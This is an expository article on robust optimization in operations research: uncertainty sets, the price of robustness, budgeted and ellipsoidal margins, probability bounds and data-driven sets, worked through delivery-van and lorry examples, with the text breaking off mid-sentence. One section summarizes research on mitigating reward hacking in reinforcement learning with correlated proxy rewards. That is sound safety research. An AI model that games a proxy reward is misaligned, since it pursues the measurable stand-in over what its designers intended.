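# Uncertainty sets and the price of robustness: how operations research sizes caution, and what that teaches about AI objectives

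## Optimization when the data are uncertain

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems with uncertain data. The user picks a set of possible data values, then looks for the decision with the best guaranteed result over that set. The method comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning, and engineers apply it to supply chains, energy systems, investment and health care. Much of the debate about it concerns how large the set should be. It should be large enough for the decision to withstand ordinary errors, but not so large that the user gives up performance for unneeded protection. Artificial intelligence researchers have run into the same problem with uncertainty about a system's objective.

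### The nominal plan and the edge it sits on

An optimization problem consists of decision variables, an objective and constraints. In the linear case, the task is to choose a vector x that minimizes c·x while keeping Ax ≤ b. The textbook *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski) separates the structure of such a problem (how many variables and constraints it has) from its data, the numbers in c, A and b. *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012) sorts errors in the data by origin. Some data, such as next year's demand, do not exist yet and have to be forecast. Others, such as the strength of a raw material, drift around their measured values. Errors also arise when people carry out the plan, because a machine runs slightly above or below its computed setting. These execution errors can be treated as data errors, because each term in a constraint is a coefficient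 times a variable, so a 1% error in the variable has the same effect as a 1% error in the coefficient.

The *nominal problem* is the one a planner solves by treating the best estimates as exact. Its solution is fragile even when the estimates are good. An optimizer improves the objective until a constraint stops it, so the best plan normally meets at least one constraint exactly. If that constraint contains an uncertain number, and the error is equally likely to go either way, the plan violates it about half the time.

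Suppose a delivery van can carry 100 kg and each parcel weighs 20 kg, give or take 2. The nominal plan loads five parcels, which fill the van exactly. If the errors are symmetric, the real load exceeds 100 kg on about half of all trips. More accurate scales would make the overloads smaller but no less frequent, so even if the parcels weighed 20 kg give or take 20 grams, the van would still be overloaded about half the time. To be safe for every weight in the original range, a dispatcher has to plan for 22 kg per parcel. Five parcels would then weigh 110 kg and four would weigh 88 kg, so the dispatcher loads four.

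The *price of robustness* is the loss in nominal objective value that the planner accepts in return for protection. Here it is one parcel in five, or 20%. More than half of that loss arises because parcels can't be divided. If the dispatcher could load fractions of a parcel, the van would take 100/22, or about 4.5 of them, and the loss would be 9%. But four parcels are safe up to 25 kg each, so a dispatcher who plans for an extra 2 kg per parcel is protected against an extra 5 kg with no further loss.

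The robust plan for the van is the nominal plan with one parcel removed, but protection can also change what kind of plan is best. In an example from Ben-Tal and colleagues, a company makes a drug by extracting an active agent from either of two raw materials. The nominal plan buys only the second material, because its agent is slightly cheaper ($9,995 a gram against $10,000), and has a predicted profit of $8,820. But the strength of that material varies by 2%, and in the half of cases where it is low, the company has to cut output and earns $6,929. The robust plan buys only the first material, whose strength varies by 0.5%, and guarantees $8,295, so its price of robustness is about 6%. Once the company adjusts output to the amount of agent it has, the nominal plan earns only $7,843 on average, which is less than the robust plan guarantees. The price of robustness is measured against the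 nominal plan's predicted profit, which may be a poor guide to what that plan earns. Nominal solutions to real problems can fail much more badly, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) found in *Robust optimization* for antenna designs and the NETLIB collection of test problems.

### The robust counterpart

The *uncertainty set*, written U, is the set of data values against which the planner wants protection. For the van it contains every combination of parcel weights between 18 and 22 kg. The *robust counterpart* of a problem requires every constraint to hold for all data in U and optimizes the worst case of the objective. If f(x, u) is the cost of decision x when the data turn out to be u, it reads

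min over x of max over u in U of f(x, u).

Uncertainty in the objective looks like a different matter from uncertainty in a constraint, but a small trick turns one into the other. Add a variable t and solve

minimize t, subject to f(x, u) ≤ t for every u in U.

For any fixed x, the smallest t that satisfies all these constraints is the worst-case cost of x, so minimizing t finds the same decision as before. The new objective, t, contains no uncertain data, because all of it is now in the constraints. Results about uncertain constraints therefore apply to uncertain objectives, which matters when only the objective is uncertain.

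When U is an interval or a ball, it contains infinitely many points, so the robust counterpart has infinitely many constraints. This is no trouble for the van, because the heaviest parcels are obviously the worst case. For harder problems, Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) describe two methods in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*. The first replaces the worst-case calculation inside each constraint with an equivalent finite set of conditions. The second solves the problem for a short list of scenarios, searches U for a scenario in which the solution violates a constraint, adds it to the list and solves again. In their experience, the second method often finishes after a few rounds.

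Ben-Tal and colleagues state three assumptions behind the basic model. The planner fixes every decision before seeing the data. The planner is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside U. No constraint violation, however small, is acceptable when the data fall inside U. Each assumption can be too strict or too lax for a given application. If all four parcels in the van weigh 26 kg, the van is overloaded, but the guarantee does not apply because 26 kg lies outside the set.

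The assumption about timing has a less obvious drawback. Suppose two depots must each stock enough for local demand, and total demand never exceeds one tonne, but nobody knows how it will split. The basic robust counterpart requires each depot to hold a full tonne, because it checks each constraint separately and the worst case for either depot is that all the demand arrives there. The two worst cases cannot happen together, but that fact reduces the required stock only if some decisions can wait until more is known about demand.

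### Three choices

The designer of an uncertainty set must first decide which numbers are uncertain. The van example assumes that the parcel weights are uncertain and the 100 kg limit is exact. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski made a similar assumption across their test problems. They treated a coefficient like −15.79081 as an uncertain measurement and a plain 1 as an exact part of the problem's structure.

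The next choice is the set's shape. A *box set* lets every coefficient take its worst value at the same time, which is sensible if one faulty scale weighed all the parcels but rather pessimistic if the errors are independent. Ellipsoidal sets exclude some of these cases by limiting the combined squared deviation, and budgeted sets do so by limiting how many coefficients can deviate together. Neither helps the little van, since a single heavy parcel among five is enough to overload it. A lorry that carries 1,000 kg does benefit. It takes 50 parcels on the nominal plan, 45 under the box set, and 49 if the dispatcher assumes that at most ten parcels reach 22 kg while the rest weigh no more than 20 kg.

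Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) give a more precise reason to care about the set's shape in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They study sets whose members are probability distributions rather than single data values, and measure how fast the expected cost of a decision rises as the true distribution moves away from the estimated one. For one common family of sets, this sensitivity is the standard deviation of the cost, and for another it is the gap between the highest and lowest possible cost. Two planners who have the same data but use different families therefore guard against different things, so it makes little sense to call a decision robust without naming the set.

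The planner must still choose the size of the set. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) gives the rough rule for an investor that a bigger set lowers both the expected return and the chance of a loss. Gotoh and colleagues recommend solving the problem for many sizes to trace this trade-off, then picking a point on the curve. *Inverse robustness*, which *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) discusses for chemical plants, instead fixes the highest acceptable price of robustness and looks for the largest set the design can withstand at that price. For a dispatcher willing to give up 20%, that set is parcels of 20 kg give or take 5 kg. People who disagree about a safety margin can then at least see how much performance each kilogram of it takes away.

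*Conservatism* is protection that exceeds what the intended guarantee requires and reduces performance. We can therefore call an uncertainty set too large only after stating the guarantee it was meant to provide.

### Limiting the probability of failure instead

An alternative to using a set is to use a probability. The *violation probability* of a decision is the probability that it breaks a constraint when the real data arrive, and a planner can require this probability to stay below some tolerance ε, say 1%. In the lorry example, if the parcels' errors are independent and spread evenly over their range, a load of 49 parcels exceeds the limit less than once in a hundred trips. The 45-parcel load never exceeds it, so removing the last fraction of a percent of risk means carrying four fewer parcels.

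Ben-Tal and colleagues object that this approach requires the data to be random, the planner to know their distribution, and a probability guarantee to mean something to the person who bears the risk. They give the example of a pension. The law of large numbers applies to someone who plays a lottery every week for decades, but each person plays the "pension fund lottery" only once. The approach is also hard to compute. Even for a single linear constraint with independent, uniformly distributed errors, calculating the violation probability exactly is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it. In a ten-asset investment example from Bertsimas and colleagues, finding the portfolio with the lowest exact probability of loss at each of eight required levels of expected return took about 5.2 hours in total on a laptop of the time. Solving 600 robust problems on the same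 assets took just under ten minutes.

In their textbook, Ben-Tal and colleagues also argue that engineers like to add a margin, and that they can always enlarge a set, whereas probabilities have to sum to one. This seems only half right. A planner with a probability model can add a margin by lowering ε or by requiring protection under a whole family of distributions, and Ben-Tal and colleagues acknowledge the second option. If the family contains every distribution on U, the requirement becomes the robust counterpart. They also accept that where the randomness is real and well understood, as in mass production or communications, planning for the worst case can be too conservative to be practical. A planner can combine the two approaches by using what is known about the errors to choose a set, and then working out a bound on the resulting violation probability.

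### From Wald to Soyster

The robust counterpart is based on an older rule for choosing under uncertainty, the *worst-case rule*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the rule into statistics in work published between 1939 and 1950. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich traces the idea back to eighteenth-century work on measurement errors.

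| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The rule picks A, although C has a higher payoff in three of the five scenarios. If the decision maker removes Scenario 3 from the list as too far-fetched, the worst payoff of C rises to 5 and the rule picks C. The rule assigns no likelihoods to scenarios, so it provides no basis for deciding whether to remove Scenario 3, and whoever draws up the list makes much of the decision.

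Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973) brought this way of thinking into linear optimization. In his model, the resources that one unit of an activity uses can be any vector in a given set, instead of one fixed vector. A plan is feasible if the sum of these sets, each scaled by the amount of its activity, lies inside the set of available resources. In the van, each parcel uses between 18 and 22 kg. Loading four parcels is feasible because they use between 72 and 88 kg, which is inside the available range of 0 to 100 kg. Loading five is infeasible because they could use as much as 110 kg. Soyster showed that when the resource sets have a special form, an ordinary linear program solves the problem.

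Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two publications on the subject in the next two decades, before several groups independently revived it around 1997. A weakness of the interval version of the model, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out, is that it guards against all the errors taking their most dangerous values together, which is very unlikely when errors are random. Much of the later work on the shape of uncertainty sets is an attempt to keep Soyster's guarantee, or nearly all of it, with a smaller loss in the objective.

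### When the objective is the uncertain thing

An *admissible value set* is the set of value functions that the designers of an AI system all still accept as statements of what it should pursue. If they cannot narrow the set to one function, they can apply the worst-case rule, so that the system chooses the action whose lowest value over the set is highest. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds such a set for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The designers can write down only a proxy for the reward they want. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy on the situations that an existing reference policy visits, and they train the system against the worst reward that fits this assumption. The number r acts as a size parameter. The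 penalty for straying from the reference policy has a weight of √(1 − r²)/r relative to the proxy reward, which is about 0.5 when r is 0.9 and about 3.2 when r is 0.3. Designers who trust their proxy less therefore get a system that stays closer to what the reference policy already does, and with a low enough r it may do little else. Choosing r is like the dispatcher's choice of margin, except that the dispatcher can check the estimate afterwards by weighing the parcels.

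### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A proof can bound the violation probability for every problem that meets its assumptions, but it does not establish whether real errors meet them. Experiments with simulated errors measure the price of robustness for particular problems, though the experimenter also chooses the errors. Stock-market history supplies errors that no experimenter designed, but it is a single run, and so noisy that it is hard to tell a good method from a lucky one. Simulations of power systems are closer to daily practice because they include sequential decisions and monetary costs. Their results are only as good as their models of demand and wind. Only the experiments on trained AI systems make the objective itself uncertain. To score the outcome, the experimenter has to write down a true reward and hide it from the system, but nobody has a true reward to write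 down outside the laboratory.

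## What theory says about the shape and size of a set

Most proofs about uncertainty sets concern a single linear constraint, a₁x₁ + ... + aₙxₙ ≤ b, with uncertain coefficients and an exact limit b. The basic robust counterpart checks each constraint separately, so a formula for one constraint can be applied to each constraint in a problem. We write each coefficient as aⱼ = āⱼ + zⱼâⱼ, where āⱼ is the best estimate, âⱼ is the largest deviation the planner thinks possible, and zⱼ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. An error in coefficient j can add at most dⱼ = âⱼ|xⱼ| to the left-hand side. We call dⱼ the *exposure* of the decision to that coefficient.

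To protect the constraint, the planner has to leave room for the worst total error:

ā₁x₁ + ... + āₙxₙ + (safety margin) ≤ b.

The safety margin is the largest value of z₁d₁ + ... + zₙdₙ over all z in the set, so its formula depends on the set's shape.

### The margin each shape adds

Suppose a van carries five items whose weights may be off by up to 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 kg. A box set allows every error to take its worst value at once, so the margin must be the sum of the five maximum errors, 16 kg.

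An ellipsoidal set allows any z with z₁² + ... + zₙ² ≤ Ω². Errors limited in this way do the most harm when they are proportional to the exposures. Setting zⱼ = Ωdⱼ/√(d₁² + ... + dₙ²) gives a margin of

Ω√(d₁² + ... + dₙ²),

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality rules out anything larger. For the five items the square root is 8.1 kg, so with Ω = 1.5 the margin is 12.2 kg. In this worst case the first item is 6.6 kg too heavy, although it can't really be more than 6 kg too heavy. An ellipsoid with Ω = 1 just fits inside the box, but larger ones stick out of it, and planners often keep only the part inside.

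A budgeted set keeps every zⱼ between −1 and 1 and also requires |z₁| + ... + |zₙ| ≤ Γ. The worst case allocates Γ to the largest exposures first, up to 1 each. With Γ = 2, the margin is 6 + 4 = 10 kg. With Γ = 2.5, it also includes half of the third-largest exposure, for a total of 11.5 kg.

The shape of the set can change which decision is best, as well as how much safety margin it needs. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, consider an investor choosing among 150 shares. As expected returns rise from 15% to 20% across the shares, possible deviations rise from about 2 to 29 percentage points. Under the box set, the investor puts everything into the share with the best worst case, which here is the safest one, and expects a return of 15%. Under an ellipsoidal set with Ω = 1.5, the best plan is to divide the money equally among all 150 shares, with an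 expected return of 17.5%. Spreading the money doesn't help under the box set because all the shares do badly at once in its worst case.

### How duality makes the budgeted margin linear

Adding up the Γ largest exposures is easy once x is fixed, but the margin depends on x, which the optimizer is still choosing. A planner could write a separate constraint for every group of Γ coefficients, but with 100 coefficients and Γ = 10, that would take more than 17 trillion constraints. Linear programming duality avoids this. Gorissen and colleagues give the general derivation in three steps, which for the budgeted set are as follows.

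Step 1 is to write the margin as its own small linear program. Negative values of zⱼ never increase the total, so the problem is to maximize d₁z₁ + ... + dₙzₙ subject to z₁ + ... + zₙ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1.

Step 2 is to put a price on each limit. Let q ≥ 0 be the price of the shared budget and pⱼ ≥ 0 the price of the limit on zⱼ, and require q + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ for every j. Then

d₁z₁ + ... + dₙzₙ ≤ (q + p₁)z₁ + ... + (q + pₙ)zₙ ≤ Γq + p₁ + ... + pₙ.

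Any values of q and the pᵢ that meet the requirement therefore give an upper limit on the margin, and by strong duality the lowest such limit equals the margin. For the five items with Γ = 2.5, setting q = 3, p₁ = 3, p₂ = 1 and the rest to zero gives 7.5 + 4 = 11.5 kg, as before.

Step 3 is to put the prices into the original constraint:

ā₁x₁ + ... + āₙxₙ + Γq + p₁ + ... + pₙ ≤ b,

with q + pⱼ ≥ âⱼyⱼ and −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ for every j. The variables yⱼ stand in for |xⱼ|. The planner doesn't have to ask for the lowest prices, because if any valid prices satisfy the constraint, the true margin satisfies it too. Everything is now linear, and the cost is 2n + 1 extra variables.

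The ellipsoidal margin contains a square root, so its robust counterpart is a conic quadratic program instead of a linear one. According to Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, interior-point methods solve such programs with roughly the same effort as a linear program of similar size. The budgeted set has a clearer advantage when the costs are uncertain and the decisions are yes-or-no, such as which roads to include in a route. For a fixed q, the robust problem is the nominal problem with altered costs, and the best q is either zero or one of the deviations. Bertsimas and Sim, who introduced the budgeted set, used this in 2003 to show that a planner can solve the robust problem by solving n + 1 nominal problems and keeping the best solution.

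### From a margin to a probability

So far the sizes Ω and Γ are arbitrary. To connect them to a violation probability, suppose that the zⱼ are independent and average zero. With the ellipsoidal margin, the violation probability is then at most exp(−Ω²/2). To prove this, let S be the total error and m the margin. For any positive t, S exceeds m only if exp(tS) exceeds exp(tm). By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is at most the average of exp(tS) divided by exp(tm). Because the errors are independent, the average of exp(tS) is a product with one factor per coefficient. Each factor is at most exp(t²dⱼ²/2), since zⱼ stays between −1 and 1. Choosing t to minimize the resulting bound gives exp(−Ω²/2).

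The bound does not depend on the number of coefficients. Setting Ω = 3.03 keeps the violation probability at or below 1% whether the constraint has 20 uncertain terms or 20,000. With 100 equal exposures, the box set requires a margin 100 times the size of one exposure, while this ellipsoid requires about 30 times.

The bound applies to the probability that the constraint fails, which can be far smaller than the probability that the data fall outside the set. In an example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, every coefficient is always at one end of its range or the other, and Ω = 6. If there are more than 36 coefficients, the ellipsoid contains no vector that can occur, yet the constraint fails less than once in ten million cases, because the data almost always fall outside the set in a direction that does not violate the constraint.

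Gorissen and colleagues warn that planners sometimes make the set far too large by requiring it to contain the true data with high probability. With ten independent, normally distributed errors and a 5% tolerance for violating the constraint, a ball that contains the errors 95% of the time has a radius of 4.28 standard deviations, but a radius of 1.645 is enough. The larger ball is conservative in the strict sense, because it makes the margin 2.6 times as big as necessary and cuts the probability of violation to about one in 100,000 when the planner asked for 5%.

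For the budgeted set, the corresponding bound is exp(−Γ²/2n). Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021), in *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, derive both bounds from one formula, exp(−ρ²/2), where ρ is the shortest distance from the set's center to its boundary, ignoring any boundary set by limits that the true errors can never exceed. For an ellipsoidal set, this distance is Ω in every direction. For a budgeted set, it is shortest in the direction of many small errors of equal size, where it is Γ/√n, which gives the bound above.

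When the exposures are all equal, the two bounds give the same margin. When they are unequal, the ellipsoid cut off by the box never needs a larger margin than the budgeted set with the same guarantee, because it lies inside that set. The choice is therefore partly between the ellipsoid's slightly better objective and the budgeted set's easier problem.

### How large Γ has to be

The bound exp(−Γ²/2n) is rather loose. If the errors are also symmetric, a sharper one is available, which Bertsimas and Sim published in 2004. With ν = (Γ + n)/2, and μ the fractional part of ν, the violation probability is at most

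2⁻ⁿ × [(1 − μ)·C(n, ⌊ν⌋) + the sum of C(n, l) for l from ⌊ν⌋ + 1 to n],

where C(n, l) is the number of ways to choose l items from n. When ν is a whole number, this is the probability that heads outnumber tails by at least Γ in n tosses of a fair coin. A hundred tosses produce 62 heads or more about 1% of the time, a lead of 24, and so 100 coefficients need a Γ of just over 24.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ for 1%, simple bound | Γ for 1%, binomial bound | Share of coefficients |
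|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

The needed share falls because independent errors partly cancel. The largest plausible total error grows in proportion to √n, while the box margin grows in proportion to n. For the larger problems in the table, Γ is close to 1 + 2.33√n, where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds 1% of the time. A planner with four times as many coefficients therefore needs only about twice the budget.

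With few coefficients, a set smaller than the box saves almost no margin. Five errors all go the wrong way in one case out of 32, or about 3%, so a 1% guarantee has to cover all five at once. In general the binomial bound cannot fall below 2⁻ⁿ for n coefficients, which is still above 1% when n is six or less. With equal exposures and Ω = 3.03, an ellipsoid that is not cut off at the box needs a larger margin than the box whenever there are nine or fewer coefficients.

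The 1,000 kg lorry from the previous section shows how much the guarantee reduces the load in an ordinary case. The binomial bound requires a Γ of about 17, which allows 48 parcels, compared with 45 under the box set. A load of 49 was safe enough with evenly spread errors, but it would overload the lorry on about 8% of trips if every parcel were exactly 2 kg too heavy or too light. The bound has to hold for every symmetric distribution, including this one, so the dispatcher loads one parcel fewer than would be safe if the errors were known to be evenly spread.

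These probabilities also apply to each constraint separately. A plan with 50 constraints, each with a violation probability of up to 1%, might break at least one of them half the time. To keep the total at most 1%, the planner can allow each constraint 0.02%. This fiftyfold reduction raises Ω only from 3.03 to 4.13.

### When errors have a common cause

These results depend mostly on independence, which is also the assumption that real data are most likely to violate. Suppose one faulty scale weighed all the lorry's parcels, so every weight is wrong by the same amount. A dispatcher who relies on the earlier budgeted set with Γ = 10 loads 49 parcels. This leaves 20 kg of room, which an error of 0.41 kg per parcel uses up. If the scale's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2 kg, the lorry is overloaded on about 40% of trips.

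The remedy is to count sources of error instead of coefficients. Let v₁, ..., v_K be independent sources, each between −1 and 1, and let gₖⱼ be the effect of source k on coefficient j. The decision's exposure to source k is |gₖ₁x₁ + ... + gₖₙxₙ|. All the formulas above still hold with these exposures and with K in place of n. One faulty scale is a single source, so Γ must be 1 and the lorry carries 45 parcels. If the parcels come in nearly equal numbers from ten depots, each with its own scale, then Γ is 8.2 out of 10 and the lorry carries 46. Most of the saving in the table is lost, even though the number of parcels is the same.

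Models of this kind are common in practice. Gorissen and colleagues mention the Fama–French model in finance, which explains the returns of any number of assets with three factors. If those factors were the only uncertainty, a 1% guarantee would require full protection against all three, however many assets the investor held. But the effects of a single source of uncertainty can cancel within a decision. If an investor holds one share that gains from a higher oil price and another that loses from it, the two effects at least partly offset each other, and a set built on the individual coefficients would miss this.

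Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet prove a bound that holds even if the planner knows nothing about how the errors are related, but it weakens to exp(−ρ²/2L), where L is the number of uncertain quantities. If each error has a known maximum, this bound is of little use, and the planner might as well use the box set. A ball of radius √L contains the whole box, so violation is impossible, yet the bound at that radius is still 61%. To justify a smaller set, the planner needs to know more about the errors, such as that they are independent, which is a strong condition.

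The formulas also assume that the ranges âⱼ and the list of sources are known. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) says that after more than twenty years of research on budgeted sets, it is still largely unclear how to construct them from data in a principled way.

### Budgets that depend on the decision

A planner normally fixes Γ before solving the problem, based on the number of coefficients that could matter, but the decision may use very few of them. Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, gives the example of finding a cheap route through Iowa's road network, which has 2,684 segments with uncertain costs. For a 1% tolerance, the binomial bound gives a Γ of about 120. The best route has fewer segments than that, so the budget covers every segment on it and the planner unintentionally ends up with the box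 set.

Poss replaces the constant Γ with a function of the decision. If a decision uses k items, the simple bound gives a budget of √(2k·ln(1/ε)), and the binomial bound gives the Γ for k coefficients instead of n. The probability guarantee stays the same because a coefficient that the decision multiplies by zero cannot contribute to a violation. In the Iowa example, the protected cost of the best route under a fixed budget stays at 408% of the nominal cost for every tolerance from 1% to 8%. Under the variable binomial budget, it falls from 310% at a tolerance of 1% to 255% at 8%.

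The variable budget makes the problem harder because the set changes with x. If the budget is a linear function of the decision plus a constant, solving n + 1 nominal problems is still enough. For a curved budget, Poss also has to solve versions of the problem that limit the number of items, which took several minutes for the road networks instead of a few seconds. The planner can avoid most of this work by solving the problem with a fixed Γ, replacing the curve with a straight line that approximates it near the size of that solution, and solving once more. For Iowa, this gives 311% at the 1% tolerance, almost the same as the exact answer.

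Poss proves that, under mild conditions, there is a limit to how much such a budget can reduce costs. With 2,000 candidate items, a 1% tolerance and the simple bound, the limit is about 75%. Getting close to that limit requires an artificial problem in which the nominal costs are zero and all the deviations are equal. In Poss's experiments, the reductions range from under 1% to 40%. For knapsack problems, *Robust combinatorial optimization with variable budgeted uncertainty* reports that the price of robustness fell by 18% on average.

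### Applying the limit theorem to the right sum

Variable budgets account for how many items a decision uses, but they still describe each error only by its largest possible size. A planner who knows the standard deviations can do better. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent errors is approximately normal, and Bandi and Bertsimas used this in 2012 to build an uncertainty set. They limited the sum of all the deviations to C√(σ₁² + ... + σₙ²), where σⱼ is the standard deviation of coefficient j and C depends on the tolerance. They also limited each deviation separately to ηⱼ.

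*Decision-Weighted Limit Theorems* (Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in this construction. The set limits the plain sum of the deviations, but the constraint depends on the sum weighted by x. In the paper's example, there are three coefficients with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, C and every ηⱼ are 1, and the decision uses only the first two coefficients. The set limits the plain sum to √3, about 1.73, so it contains the deviations (1, 1, −1), which sum to 1. Because the decision doesn't use the third coefficient, the −1 doesn't offset the other two deviations, and the decision needs a margin of 2.

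Their remedy is to apply the theorem to the weighted sum itself. With μⱼ for the mean of coefficient j, the constraint becomes

μ₁x₁ + ... + μₙxₙ + C√(σ₁²x₁² + ... + σₙ²xₙ²) ≤ b,

where C is the normal quantile for the tolerance, 1.645 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. In the example the margin falls from 2 to 1.41. This is an ellipsoidal margin with standard deviations in place of largest deviations, and with a smaller multiplier than the 3.03 that the general bound requires. For the lorry with evenly spread errors it allows 49 parcels, one more than the binomial bound.

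Their containment theorem shows that, for the same C, the weighted set lies inside the unweighted one if ηⱼ ≥ Cσⱼ for every j. Every decision that is feasible under the unweighted set is then feasible under the weighted one, so the best objective value is at least as good. The proof shows that the weighted set stays within both limits of the unweighted set. Each coefficient deviates by at most Cσⱼ, which is at most ηⱼ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality keeps the plain sum within its limit.

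The condition matters when the planner has tight limits on individual coefficients. Suppose a decision uses one coefficient whose error has a standard deviation of 1 and a limit of 1.2, and the tolerance is 5%. The old construction adds a margin of 1.2, while the new one adds 1.645, which is larger than any possible error.

The new margin is smaller partly because its guarantee is weaker. The exponential and binomial bounds hold for any number of coefficients, but the normal approximation becomes accurate only as many errors of similar importance add up. Bertsimas and colleagues measure how much one error dominates with a ratio R(x), the largest term σⱼ|xⱼ| divided by the standard deviation of the whole sum. It is 1 if one item causes all the variation and 1/√n if n items contribute equally. They prove that the violation probability is at most ε plus an amount that shrinks to zero as R(x)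 does, but the proof does not give that amount for a given decision. In their knapsack tests with a 5% tolerance, the average violation probability was between 3.45% and 4.95%, depending on the distribution. The new margin also tends to save the most when R(x) is small.

The same approach works for errors so prone to extreme values that they have no finite variance, although it reduces the margin less relative to the box set. The paper treats *stable* distributions, whose tails are heavier the further an index α falls below 2. With n equal exposures, the margin grows like n^(1/α). Going from one exposure to 100 multiplies the margin by 10 when the variance is finite, by about 22 when α is 1.5, and by 100 under the box set.

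A margin that depends on the decision has to be worked out separately for each constraint. It also causes problems when some decisions wait for information, because the weights in the sum then depend on the data and so are random. Bertsimas and colleagues accept that the older kind of set has an advantage here, since one fixed set can protect all the constraints and the later decisions together.

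## Sets calibrated from data

The formulas in the previous section need inputs such as the largest possible error in each coefficient, the standard deviation of that error, or a list of independent sources of error. Planners more often have past observations, such as the total weight of parcels on each of the last 1,000 days. Several methods build an uncertainty set directly from such data.

### Containing the data or protecting the decision

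One way to use the file is to draw a set that contains, say, 95% of outcomes. Gorissen and colleagues warned that such a set is usually much larger than a 5% tolerance requires. In their example with ten errors, a ball large enough to keep the decision within that tolerance contains the errors only about 1% of the time.

*Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) gives the condition an uncertainty set must meet to guarantee that a robust plan satisfies a linear constraint with probability at least 1 − ε. The constraint has the form v·u ≤ b, where u is the uncertain data and the decision determines the weights v. The *support function* of a set is the largest value of v·u over the set, and a robust plan must keep it at or below b. The *value at risk* is the smallest number that v·u stays at or below with probability at least 1 − ε. A bounded, closed, convex set gives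 the guarantee for every linear constraint exactly when its support function is at least as large as the value at risk for every v.

The condition is sufficient because if a plan satisfies the constraint for the whole set, b is at least the support function. It is therefore at least the value at risk, so the real data satisfy the constraint with probability at least 1 − ε. The condition is also necessary. Suppose the support function is below the value at risk for some v, and let b equal the support function for that v. Then the plan is feasible in the robust problem, but the real data violate the constraint with probability above ε.

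The set therefore has to reach far enough in each direction taken separately, which it can do while leaving out almost all the data.

### From a hypothesis test to a set

The planner can't compute the value at risk without knowing the distribution. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore use a hypothesis test, which rejects a proposed distribution if the data would be too surprising under it. Their guarantee involves both the tolerated violation probability ε and the probability α that the sample is unrepresentative enough for the test to reject the true distribution.

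Suppose a depot receives 100 kg of parcels on a quiet day and 150 kg on a busy one, and 50 of the last 1,000 days were busy. The manager sets both ε and α to 10%. The method has five steps.

1. Assume something about the distribution. Here, only the two outcomes are possible and each day is an independent draw.
2. Choose a test. If outcome i made up a share p̂ᵢ of N observations, Pearson's chi-squared test rejects the probabilities pᵢ when N times the sum of (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²/pᵢ exceeds a threshold from a standard table. For two outcomes and α = 10%, the threshold is 2.71.
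3. Keep every distribution that the test does not reject. If p is the probability of a busy day, the condition is 1,000(p − 0.05)²/(p(1 − p)) ≤ 2.71, which holds for p between 4.0% and 6.3%.
4. Find an upper bound on the value at risk over all the remaining distributions. For discrete data, the method uses the *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst ε of cases, which is never smaller than the value at risk. If 6.3% of days are busy, the worst tenth of days are 63% busy and 37% quiet, and average about 131 kg.
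5. Read off the set whose support function equals this bound. Here it is the interval from 100 to 131 kg, so the manager provides room for 131 kg.

The steps are the same with more outcomes. The set then consists of all weighted averages of the outcomes in which outcome j has a weight of at most pⱼ/ε, for some probabilities pⱼ that the test does not reject. An outcome can be a vector, such as the loads at ten depots on one day, so the set accounts for errors that tend to occur together.

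The guarantee holds because the true distribution passes the test with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, the bound in step 4 is at least as large as the distribution's value at risk in every direction, as the condition above requires.

If the manager had only 100 days of records, five of them busy, the set would reach 149.6 kg, barely below the 150 kg that needs no data. With unlimited data it would shrink to 125 kg. But if 5% of days really are busy, room for 100 kg is enough on 95% of days, which already meets the 10% tolerance. The extra 25 kg, which more data cannot remove, comes from step 4. When several numbers are uncertain, the value at risk is usually not a convex function of v. Every support function is convex, so the method has to replace the value at risk with a larger convex function.

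### Continuous data

Weights and returns usually vary continuously, so there is no short list of outcomes to test. If the uncertain numbers are independent and have known ranges, Bertsimas and colleagues apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each one. The test compares cumulative distributions, which give the probability of a result at or below each value, and keeps every distribution whose curve stays within a band around the observed curve.

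For one number, 100 observations and α = 10%, the band extends about 12 percentage points either way. A distribution within the band can put 12% of its probability at the top of the range, even if no observation came near it. A planner with a 10% tolerance then has to plan for the top of the range, so the data don't help. Bringing the 12-point margin below the tolerance takes about 150 observations for a 10% tolerance and about 15,000 for a 1% tolerance. The method does better with many independent numbers, because the set also limits how far all of them together can depart from typical values.

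A set based on moments needs neither a list of outcomes nor independence. The test keeps every distribution whose mean and covariances are close enough to those of the sample. The worst value at risk over these distributions is

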